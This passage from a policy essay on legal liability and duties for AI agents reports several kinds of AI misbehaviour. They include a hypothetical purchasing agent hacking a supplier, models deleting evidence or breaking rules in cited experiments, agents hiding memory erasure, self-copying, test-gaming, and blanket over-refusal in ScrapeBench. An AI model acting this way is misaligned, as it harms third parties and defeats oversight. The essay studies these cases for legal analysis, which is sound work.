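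Knobel's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025) adds a simpler requirement, that every company have at least one verified human who accepts liability. Knobel imagines an agent that is told to design the most appealing shoe and decides to test its appeal by selling it. To do so, the agent forms a company online under a false name or buys an existing one. Knobel would check the human's identity when a company is formed and whenever its ownership changes. He would also suspend online company formation until officials can reliably detect fake videos. A suspension would inconvenience many honest founders, such as those in Estonia, where a company can be formed online in under two hours. The verified human might also be a nominee with no money, although a nominee who faced personal liability would have more reason to ask what the company was doing.

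### Privacy, evasion and models that anyone can run

A full record of what someone's agent bought, read and wrote would reveal a great deal about that person. *How to Count AIs* compares its credentials to payment cards. A shop can see that a card is valid, but the bank normally discloses the cardholder's identity only through legal process. That privacy is hard to reconcile with the paper's requirement that A-corps publicly record changes of ownership. *Law at the Speed of AI* would keep names and the contents of contracts out of its register. That protects users but makes it harder for outsiders to notice when one person controls hundreds of agents. Knobel similarly objects to secrecy because businesses may never learn that they are dealing with a company with no humans in it.

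Registration also works only if businesses turn away agents without valid credentials. A seller of illegal goods would prefer not to know who is buying, and an honest seller may skip the check to avoid losing a customer. *How to Count AIs* would therefore make registration compulsory for agents that deal with the public, and penalise businesses that fail to check. It also considers a narrower rule for high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare, which would cost less but not cover an order for oak boards. Some companies may not know which agents they are responsible for. *Law at the Speed of AI* asserts, without giving figures, that agents already run in most organisations without official approval.

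Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to control. Their users do not need an account with the developer, so the developer may have no log of what they do. Users can also remove the safeguards, as some have done with a model that OpenAI released. Banks, cloud companies and online shops could still refuse to deal with unregistered agents, which would work better as more of them took part. Such refusals would be less effective against an agent that runs on its owner's computer or copies itself onto other people's machines. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites October 2026 research by Anthropic suggesting that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre, and lists vehicles, drones and robots among the devices that could run them.

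## Laws that make a person or company answer for an AI agent

Even when it is clear whose agent acted, whether anyone must pay depends on liability law. Legislatures in the United States and Europe have begun to write liability rules with AI in mind. Most of these rules remove an excuse or make a claim easier to prove, but few make a company pay if it took reasonable care.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

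California's AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its rule, in section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In the timber case, this would cover the AI company, the furniture maker and even the office manager. The rule applies to civil claims, not criminal trials.

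The California legislature banned the excuse before it had worked for anyone. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for senators, found no defendant who had used it successfully, and its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which fits the bill's text better.

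TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the bill might keep out any evidence about an AI system's behaviour. The Senate amended it in September 2025, and the final text leaves a defendant free to argue that:

- the AI did not cause the loss
- nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm
- another person or company was at fault

The plaintiff also still has to prove everything the claim normally requires, including a duty of care and carelessness.

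The foreseeability argument is close to the one the statute forbids. The AI company could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent broke into the supplier's system on its own. But it could use the same logs to argue that no reasonable developer would have expected a purchasing agent to do this. Judges will have to distinguish between the two arguments. AB 316 is most useful against a defendant who blames the AI for acting independently. It helps much less with a claim like the timber supplier's, which is more likely to fail on duty or causation.

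The rule may matter more when a jury divides the blame. The statute lets a defendant argue that "any other person or entity" was at fault, and an AI agent is probably neither. A jury could therefore assign 30% of the fault to the furniture maker and 70% to the AI company, but it could not assign half to the agent and leave the supplier to bear half the loss. For financial losses, California generally lets a plaintiff collect the whole award from any liable defendant. The supplier could collect all $2 million from the AI company, which could then try to recover $600,000 from the furniture maker.

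Utah had adopted a narrower rule in 2024. As enacted, *S.B. 149* stopped a business accused of breaking consumer protection law from defending itself by arguing that generative AI had made the unlawful statement or done the unlawful act.

### States that deny AI personhood

Four states have laws in force that exclude AI from legal personhood:

| State | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Prohibits granting personhood to AI |
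| North Dakota | 2023 | Leaves AI out of the general definition of "person" in state law |
| Utah | 2024 | Forbids courts, the legislature and other public bodies to grant AI legal personhood or recognise it |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Leaves AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines out of the definition of "person" |

The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* and the Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) directly prohibit legal personhood for AI. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* and the Tennessee law summarised in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) only define a word. Courts use such a definition when they read other statutes, but it does not stop the legislature from giving AI some legal status under another name.

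Liability was not the original reason for these laws. Liebman found that farming interests had brought the issue to the Idaho bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, because they worried about legal rights for animals. As evidence about AI, Nichols cited a planned Texas brothel whose robots, she said, were about to receive workers' rights. Her first draft, which she replaced within a week, denied personhood to "animals", a word that includes humans, and did not protect companies. North Dakota's original bill would also have denied personhood to corporations.

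Newer bills deal more directly with blame. In March 2026, Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a bill on AI personhood. Its sponsor, Representative Maynard, said it would prevent companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". But Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) records no progress on the bill after April 21. Maynard told a reporter he would look for ways to revive some of his ideas on AI, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Similar bills were pending in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri in June.

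Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a proposal in September 2026 that has not yet become law. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that it would confirm that AI cannot be a person or a shield from criminal liability. Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, says it aims to stop people from escaping responsibility just because they used AI to carry out a crime. Criminal law already covers most such people, since someone who tells an agent to steal intends to steal. The office manager who asked for cheap oak is a harder case, and the proposal would cover her only if it also changed the rules on intent.

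Tony Rost, who runs an organisation concerned with AI consciousness, criticises these laws in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). He objects that they settle the question of AI consciousness permanently, with no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing new science. He suggests that each law lapse after ten years unless the legislature renews it. "Permanently" is too strong, because a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute at any time, but an expiry date would force lawmakers to reconsider the question.

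The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, sued Utah over its law in January 2025. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional. According to Rost, the group also argues that the legislature has taken over a decision that belongs to judges. The case was still pending when he wrote in June 2026.

### What a personhood ban does not fix

A ban removes the AI agent as a possible defendant, but the timber supplier could not have collected anything from the agent anyway. The ban does not require anyone else to pay. An Idaho supplier would still have to find out whose agent broke in, prove carelessness and causation, and hope that the defendant had $2 million.

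Defining "person" to exclude AI can even make the problem more visible. If a North Dakota statute says that no "person" may enter a computer without permission, an AI agent cannot break it. The furniture maker breaks it only if a court treats the agent's entry as the firm's own. That requires an attribution rule, which treats an agent's act, knowledge or intent as that of a particular person or company, and a personhood ban does not contain one.

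These laws also don't stop software from running a company. Idaho's statute preserves the status of companies and other entities that its law recognised before July 1, 2022, so a founder could still hand an ordinary Idaho LLC to an AI agent. The legal scholar Linda Halsey, whose work Liebman discusses, argues that Idaho should repeal the ban because it conflicts with the personhood of corporations that AI operates. A court could avoid the conflict by treating the company as the person and the software as its property, but the software would still control the company's money and contracts. The statute's protection for existing companies would not cover a company form that Idaho created later, such as an equivalent of Delaware's AIC.

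Utah's law defines legal personhood as "rights and obligations", so a court would have to decide whether the state could give an AI agent obligations alone.

The bans have some value. They would prevent a state court from accepting the argument the tribunal attributed to Air Canada, and they make it harder for state judges to extend rights to AI without a vote, much as courts once did for corporations. But state law cannot prevent a federal court from recognising a right under the US Constitution.

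### Europe's rules on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that did not exist when it released the product, but it cannot use this defence if the defect comes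 from software or updates still under its control.

Under the directive, a change in a machine after it leaves the factory does not automatically excuse its maker. This contradicts part of Matthias's argument about the elevator that learned faulty behavior. The executive in his example still could not claim compensation for missing a meeting, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses.

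An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 help in several ways:

1. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
2. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
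3. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. The third matters most for AI because it means victims don't have to explain what happened inside the model. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, is concerned that courts in different countries may apply these presumptions differently and wants official guidance. The request is reasonable because "excessive difficulties" could describe almost any lawsuit about a large AI model.

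Only human beings can claim compensation. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not purely for business use, and the loss of personal data files. These rules might help a European family in Garcia's position. The timber supplier would get nothing, because it is a company, its order records are business data and its main loss is cancelled sales. If the break-in had destroyed a customer's own drawings for a garden shed, the customer could claim the cost of restoring them.

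The directive takes effect through national laws, and many were late. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs by the summer of 2026, and twelve other countries had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) reports that national versions already differ, for example on compensation for non-material harm. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but courts there must interpret existing law to match the directive as far as they can.

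### The directive that Europe withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on carelessness. Both individuals and companies could have used it. If a defendant had broken a duty of care and this had probably influenced what the AI system did, a court could have presumed that the carelessness caused the system's behaviour, and the defendant could have tried to prove otherwise.

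This was aimed at the timber supplier's hardest problem: it could show only a 40% chance that poor training had caused the break-in. Under the proposal, the supplier might not have needed that figure. The AI company would have had to disprove the link, and it might have done so by producing the same 40% figure itself. But it would then have had to reveal how often its agents break into other people's systems, and it might have preferred to settle the case.

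The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. European businesses that lose money because of someone else's AI agent therefore still depend mainly on national law, which varies by country.

### Federal action in the United States

An executive order from June 2026 directs the Department of Justice to prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled hacking. According to Baker McKenzie, this includes using AI agents to access data illegally. The order does not create a new crime. It is aimed at people who send agents to hack, rather than at cases where, for example, a firm's agent breaks into a computer system while buying wood, without the firm's knowledge.

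Guidance from federal cybersecurity agencies may help victims more. According to Baker McKenzie, the agencies urge organisations to give agents as little access as possible, keep logs and maintain human oversight. The guidance is not binding, but a plaintiff could use it to show what a careful firm would have done. The furniture maker would struggle to argue that limiting its agent's access was an unusual precaution when the government had recommended it.

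The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026, would cover agents that serve consumers. It would require an agent to have permission from its user that is documented, limited in scope and easy to withdraw, and to keep records of what it did, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. A federal standards agency would also identify ways for agents to prove their identity to online platforms. The bill has not become law. The records it requires could help show what a user authorised, but it probably would not cover the furniture maker's agent, which works for a business.

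The SAFE AI Act would change more. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which closely fits the timber supplier's case. The supplier would still need the final text to cover purely financial losses. Nobody had formally adopted any part of the draft by December 4, 2026, and most of its measures would take another 18 months to take effect.

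### The timber supplier's claim under four rules

The supplier's prospects vary a great deal from one rule to another:

| Rule | What the supplier has to prove | Who pays | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, carelessness, and that more care would have prevented the break-in | Whichever company was careless | Probably nothing |
| Vicarious liability, if a statute extended it to AI agents | That a human buyer who did the same thing would have committed a wrong in the course of the job | The furniture maker | A $2 million award against a firm that may not have the money |
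| Strict liability for developers, if a statute imposed it for financial losses | That the agent caused the loss | The AI company | $2 million |
| Product liability | A defect, and a kind of damage that the law covers | The AI company | Nothing for lost sales in the United States, and no claim at all under the EU directive |

Vicarious liability would depend mainly on whether the break-in was part of the agent's work. An employer is usually not liable when an employee acts for purely private aims. The agent had no private aims and broke in to get oak for the furniture maker, so the supplier would have a good argument. If it won, the furniture maker would have to pay even if it had supervised the agent carefully.

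Strict liability solves the problem of the 40% chance because the supplier no longer has to show that better training would have prevented the break-in. It also gives the AI company a financial reason to train its agent properly. Suppose the company's customers run 200,000 purchasing jobs a year, with 5 break-ins per 10,000 jobs. That makes 100 break-ins a year, which proper training would reduce to 60. If each costs its victim $2 million, training prevents $80 million of harm a year. Under negligence law, the company pays nothing either way because no victim can prove causation. Under strict liability, it owes $200 million a year without the training and $120 million with it, so any training that costs less than $80 million a year saves it money.

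But if the developer always pays, the furniture maker might stop checking what its agent does. A statute could therefore let the developer recover part of the money from a careless deployer. The developer could also charge more to firms that give agents wide access without supervision.

### Using an agent's conduct as evidence against people

Some claims will still depend on human fault, and *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a way to prove it. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches several other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user gave a lawful instruction, and the developer can point out that its product has many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang think the agents' independence hides the human choices that led to the copying.

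Their remedy is for a court to examine how the AI system behaved and use this as evidence about the people behind it. The system would not become a legal person. The court would look at three features:

| Feature of the AI system | What it stands in for |
|---|---|
| Goal-directedness, or how it pursued a result | Intent |
| Predictive processing, or what it could anticipate | Foresight |
| Safety architecture, or what limits and checks it had | The standard of care |

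The court would then draw a diagram of the people, companies, and AI systems involved and use it to divide responsibility among developers, deployers, users, and anyone who modified the model. Mukherjee and Chang apply the method to a self-driving car accident, discrimination in housing and hiring, a police alert, and price-fixing by algorithms.

In the timber case, the log might show that the agent saw that the oak was out of stock, tested the login page, noted that it had no permission and continued anyway. The safety evidence might show that the AI company had a filter against hacking, but the furniture maker had given the agent a general web browser when an order form would have been enough. The diagram would connect the break-in to the office manager's request, the access the furniture maker gave the agent and the way the developer trained it.

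The evidence about safety is the strongest part of this proposal, because people chose the limits and can explain why. Inferring human intent from an agent's goals is weaker. An agent's prediction that a system was off limits does not show that anyone at the AI company predicted the break-in. The prediction is better evidence if the company had seen its agents do the same thing in tests, but then the test results prove what the company knew without the new method. Operational Agency would probably be most useful for sorting out cases with several companies and many agents, but it could not help a victim if everyone had been careful.

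### When the blame falls on the nearest human

Rules that hold a human responsible for an AI agent may put the blame on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones*, by Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology and its maker, even though the operator had little control.

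In 2018, for example, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety culture and noted that the company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

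The office manager could end up in a similar position. Suppose the furniture maker requires her to approve everything the agent does outside the firm's systems, and the agent sends her 240 requests a day. She would have two minutes for each and no time for other work. If she approved the step that led to the break-in, that step would be recorded as a human decision.

This objection is weaker in civil cases, because her employer would normally have to pay for her carelessness at work, and a court could also find the firm careless for giving her an impossible task. Neither would help her in a criminal case or if the firm dismisses her, so laws that require human oversight should also require that the person has enough time and information, and the authority to stop the agent. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, whose work appears in The Regulatory Review's survey of scholarship, want developers to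 build agents that explain their plans before acting. One readable plan would be easier for her to judge than 240 separate requests.

### Small firms and developers' risks

A small business that uses an agent can face a similar unfairness. AB 316 treats a twelve-person furniture maker the same as the company that trained the model, although the furniture maker cannot inspect or retrain the model. The supplier will often sue the furniture maker first because the business using the agent is easier to identify than the developer. The furniture maker can then blame the developer, but the developer holds the evidence it would need, and the furniture maker's contract may prevent it from recovering anything.

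Christina Lee, also in the survey, calls developers "shadow principals" because they continue to influence an agent while it works for someone else. For example, the developer of a shopping agent might use instructions hidden from the user to steer the agent towards shops that share revenue with the developer. Lee argues that agency law has no category for such developers and proposes adapting its duties of loyalty to cover them. The developers' continuing influence is a good reason not to place all the liability on deployers.

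One reason not to exempt them is that the furniture maker chose what its agent could access and saved money by not supervising it, while the timber supplier had no say. If one of the two has to carry the risk until a court can divide it, the firm that used the agent deserves less sympathy. A statute could let the victim collect from either company, then make the one that could have prevented the harm more cheaply bear most of the final cost.

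### Whether strict rules deter useful products

Strict liability raises the cost of selling any product that sometimes causes harm. Developers may respond by withholding agents from small customers, limiting what the agents can do or leaving the market. Some of the lost products would have done more good than harm.

The usual reply is that the harm costs somebody money, whoever is liable. If an agent brings its users $50 million of benefits a year and causes $80 million of losses to strangers, its developer should improve it or stop selling it. If the figures are reversed, the developer can pay for the losses out of what it charges and stay in business. This reply depends on developers being able to charge for most of the benefits their products bring. Where they cannot, the insurance or subsidies that Herbosch proposed would be fairer than leaving the victims to pay.

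The EU directive lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence rarely succeeds for most products, but it could matter more for AI, because models sometimes behave in ways that no known test would have revealed. Victims also have the most trouble proving carelessness in these cases. Member states can remove the defence under certain conditions. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow it under the old rules, so an injured person's claim may depend on which country's law applies.

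## Legal duties for AI agents without rights

Liability rules apply to people and companies, usually after harm has occurred. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues focus instead on the agent, arguing that developers should build AI agents that are loyal to their users but refuse to break the law, even when those users order them to. They also propose that the law treat agents as legal actors, with duties but not necessarily any rights.

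O'Keefe and colleagues care most that AI agents obey central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law. Their proposal does not require perfect obedience to every law, and it would let an agent run some risk of being wrong about what is legal. They are most confident that the law should require this obedience of agents that do government work, and are unsure when it should require the same of private ones.

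Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is unnecessary now that language models can read statutes and court decisions. They would rather limit agents by law than by a developer's own moral values, because elected legislatures make laws and courts can settle disputes about them. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) adds that statutes and case law already contain well-developed solutions that AI systems can learn from.

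### Why an AI agent cannot break the law today

Suppose federal investigators look into the break-in at the timber supplier. A grand jury subpoenas the furniture maker's purchasing records, and the firm's owner tells the purchasing agent to delete its logs from the week of the break-in. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, so the owner is guilty if the agent complies. A human clerk who knew about the subpoena and deleted the logs would be guilty too.

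The statute would not apply to the agent, because it covers "whoever" destroys the records, and in federal law that word includes human beings and companies but not software. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this the "law-grounding problem". Telling an AI agent to follow the law gives it nothing to follow, because no law applies to it.

A legislature could solve the problem by placing actual duties on AI agents. A court would then ask whether the agent itself had destroyed records to obstruct an investigation. The legislature could instead make the duties hypothetical, and a court would ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe calls this the "fictive" approach and accepts that it is easier to adopt because it needs no new legal category.

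The two approaches agree about the owner's order but can diverge in other cases:

| What happens | Actual duties | Hypothetical duties |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the subpoena, then deletes the logs to hide them | Illegal | Illegal |
| One copy of the agent reads the subpoena, and another copy deletes the logs without having seen it | Depends on the rule that lawmakers or courts adopt about what copies know | Depends on whether the court imagines one clerk or two |
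| A new law makes AI agents keep their logs for two years, and the agent deletes them after one | Illegal | No answer, because a human cannot break this law |

O'Keefe prefers actual duties for cases like the last two, and he expects such cases to become more common as agents act less like humans. Actual duties would also make vicarious liability easier to apply, since the agent could then commit a wrong.

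These advantages are fairly small. A legislature could tell courts how to compare copies with human employees, require the furniture maker to keep the logs, and extend vicarious liability to AI agents directly.

### Henchmen and state power

O'Keefe and colleagues call a loyal agent with no commitment to the law an "AI henchman". It would obey the law whenever breaking it would hurt its user, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. But it would delete the furniture maker's logs if the owner was better off without them and unlikely to get caught.

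Human henchmen are less dependable than AI ones. Employees have no legal duty to obey an illegal order, and following orders does not excuse them. A clerk might refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, or testify later in return for a lighter sentence. An AI agent faces no prison sentence that it could shorten by testifying, and its owner may be able to erase its memory. The agent might even erase the memory itself and hide this from the owner, who could then truthfully deny knowing about the deletion. O'Keefe and colleagues expect healthy demand for AI henchmen, because any legal limit can stop an agent from doing something a user wants.

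*Law-Following AI* is most concerned about agents that exercise state power. It gives the example of a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. A warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine because the prisoner was disrespectful to a guard. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue her under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably cover the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner cannot sue it, because the statute applies only to a "person". He also cannot recover damages from the medical staff, who believed the note, or from the state, which is immune.

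The example leaves out whoever chose and supervised the AI warden, and a court might find that person at fault. Lawmakers could also remove the state's immunity. Damages are less able to address the concern about tyranny. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. AI agents that obeyed any order would remove this obstacle.

Agents that follow the law would restore a check on a ruler's power only if the ruler could not decide what the law was. The American president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could make agents refuse to follow them. They also acknowledge that agents rigorously obeying an autocrat's laws could become a tool of repression.

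### Which law applies and what it means

Suppose a customer in Germany asks the furniture maker to erase her personal details, which appear in the logs. European privacy law generally gives her that right, with an exception for legal claims. The agent would have to work out whether an American criminal investigation falls within the exception. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues that the proposal underestimates such conflicts between legal systems.

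The law of one country can be unclear too. An agent relying on its own reading of the subpoena might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues see some appeal in having agents predict what a court would decide. The prediction would have to ignore the chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon, because none of these makes an act legal. Prediction also works badly for rules that rarely come before a court, including many limits on the executive branch.

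The purchasing agent can easily keep the logs and ask a lawyer, but other agents may not have time. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, discuss autonomous weapons, which could kill civilians if they interpreted the laws of war too loosely or endanger allied soldiers if they interpreted them too cautiously.

Hernandez Delgado also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent could comply with the letter of a subpoena by burying the incriminating messages among four million irrelevant pages. She argues that an agent needs moral or social judgment to recognise that this defeats the subpoena's purpose, and that relying on such judgment brings back the disputes about values that the proposal was meant to avoid. This is partly right, but judges routinely interpret the purpose of laws and appeals courts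 can correct them, while there is no comparable procedure for reviewing the values developers choose for an agent.

Very reliable obedience to the law has drawbacks. The *Proceedings* note that people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. A single judge's mistake could also change every agent's behaviour at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of judges, chosen at random from around the country, could hear such cases.

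### How a court would assess intent

Obstruction is a crime only if the person who destroys the records has the necessary intent. *Law-Following AI* offers several ways to apply this requirement to software. A court could treat the agent as knowing everything in the text it received, including the subpoena. It could infer intent from the owner's instructions and the agent's written reasoning. Or it could ask only whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. Delaware's draft bill already combines presumptions about an agent's knowledge and intent.

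At the 2025 workshop, participants split evenly on whether to understand human intent as an inner experience or as the best explanation of someone's behaviour. For AI systems, most favoured some version of the second view.

A developer can build a law-following agent without settling the question of intent. For example, the developer can train the agent never to delete records under subpoena, whatever the reason. Intent matters more when a court later decides whether an accidental deletion broke the law.

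### What enforces a duty on software

Courts cannot jail software or collect a fine from an agent that owns nothing, so O'Keefe and colleagues rely on design. For high-risk government work, an agent would have to pass a test of whether it follows the law before anyone could deploy it. For private agents, they consider several weaker measures:

- making developers disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably
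- making developers, deployers or users liable for agents that do not follow the law
- letting people cancel contracts that an agent obtained illegally
- designing computer chips that run only certified agents

All of these measures act on people, contracts or hardware. The agent's duty defines what counts as a breach, but someone else bears the consequences. A legislature could get much of the same protection without making agents legal actors, by requiring developers to build agents that refuse certain acts. Some workshop participants worried that the new status would distract attention from developers. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers and users would keep their responsibilities, including a duty to ensure that their agents follow the law.

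Hernandez Delgado suggests a way to penalise the agent more directly. Spain has "entities without legal personality", such as investment funds and communities of property owners, that claimants can sue and regulators can fine. Britain's authorised unit trusts, a type of investment fund, work similarly. An AI agent could likewise have a separate fund, perhaps a prepaid computing budget, to pay damages and fines. A regulator could also withdraw the agent's permission to run.

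Victims could collect from the fund, but it could run out, as a thinly funded company's assets can. It would deter the agent only if the agent tended to protect its budget. By contrast, when a Spanish investment fund is fined, human investors lose money and human managers have to explain the loss.

### Whether models obey the law when tempted

If enforcement depends on design, developers must be able to build agents that reliably refuse illegal instructions. By early 2025, OpenAI's published rules required its models to comply with applicable laws. Several experiments have since measured how models from different companies behave.

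The scenario in *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) is the closest to the subpoena example. An AI agent monitored staff messages at a fictional bank, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. An employee found evidence of fraud, planned to tell the federal authorities and confronted the chief executive. The employee then sent a message saying he was bleeding in the basement. The chief executive told the agent that he had taken care of the employee "permanently" and asked it to delete the employee's messages.

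Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times on each of 16 models. The agents deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs, and in 85 of those they reasoned explicitly about the fraud or violence first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never deleted anything. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 deleted the messages every time, while its GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time. The scenario is a single extreme story with strong instructions to obey, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how agents would behave in ordinary offices. But the difference between the two OpenAI models suggests that this kind of obedience is not inevitable.

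Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested a more ordinary case in which breaking a rule saved money. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and chose a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation covered purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier with the right environmental certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the size of the fine, and ran each combination 25 times. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across the models.

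When the researchers told the models that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. The researchers then added that the fine was $2,400, exactly what the uncertified supplier saved, and that an audit was unlikely. Because the fine was unlikely to be imposed, breaking the rule was worthwhile for a buyer who cared only about money. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, then returned to 100% when the fine was large and an audit likely. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a henchman to behave this way. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, stayed at 100% despite the small fine.

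Models broke the rule more often under deadlines. With a more neutral wording of the rule and a small fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time when the employee said the order was urgent. Adding an instruction to follow all laws "regardless of user request" brought Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100% compliance, but the other eleven models complied only 0% to 45% of the time. The neutral wording may explain some of these failures, since it was less clearly a command. In 96% of all violations, the model mentioned the regulation in its answer, so a reviewer reading the logs would usually have had a warning.

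Models also break laws when carrying out innocent requests. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on such requests, which they could carry out legally or illegally, in areas such as data protection and consumer law. The models acted legally in 38.1% to 55.3% of the runs that were counted. The exact rates are less reliable because the researchers had to discard many runs in which a model did not use the necessary tool. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the text of the relevant EU laws made little difference.

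*ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested whether six models would copy the landing pages of 1,626 websites that prohibited automated copying. Given a plain instruction to copy, five models almost never refused, and Grok refused 11% of the time. When the instruction included the website's rules and a strong legal warning, Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the prohibition 85.9% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.7%, but Qwen3 Max only 13.8%. Many of the agents that gave a reason for copying had checked the site's file of instructions for automated visitors but ignored its terms of service. Breaking a website's terms is often only a breach of contract, so these results are weaker evidence of whether agents would obey criminal law.

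Human volunteers given a similar choice declined to copy 48.9% of the prohibited sites, but also 38.9% of the sites with no prohibition, so much of their apparent obedience was general caution. Claude was even less selective when told to ignore a site's rules, refusing to copy 99.7% of the prohibited sites and 98.5% of the others. A regulator that tested only for refusals would give it a nearly perfect score for obedience. *Blind Refusal* (2026) similarly reports that language models refuse to help people evade even unjust or absurd rules.

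None of these experiments used the strongest models available in December 2026, so the results may understate what developers can now achieve. They show that a general instruction to obey the law is not enough, and that a model can pass one test and fail another with slightly different wording. Hernandez Delgado also warns that any certificate could mislead, because a capable agent may recognise a test and behave well only until it is over, so she would keep monitoring agents after deployment.

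### Whether duties create pressure for rights

Duties without rights are rare in legal history, and the main example is slavery, which O'Keefe and colleagues reject as a model for anything. They suggest that no similar status has existed since abolition because humans were the only natural beings who could follow legal reasoning, and humans are entitled to rights. They concede that once AI agents become important in the economy and society, "there may be a strong temptation to grant them rights too".

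O'Keefe argues that making agents legal actors would make it easier to grant them rights later, but would not oblige anyone to do so. He counts this as an advantage because it is unclear whether AI systems should have rights. Anyone who shares Hoel and Aguirre's fear of a "rights monster" would count it as a reason not to make agents legal actors.

The first pressure would probably be for procedural rights. If a regulator wanted to shut down the purchasing agent for deleting its logs, someone would need to be able to argue that the subpoena did not cover those logs. Workshop participants suggested that agents might need a right to a lawyer, a right to appeal and some legal defences, and the workshop's *Proceedings* accept that some such rights may be necessary. But the furniture maker could make these arguments itself, as a shipowner does when a claimant has a ship seized. This would work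 as long as somebody owned the agent and wanted to keep it.

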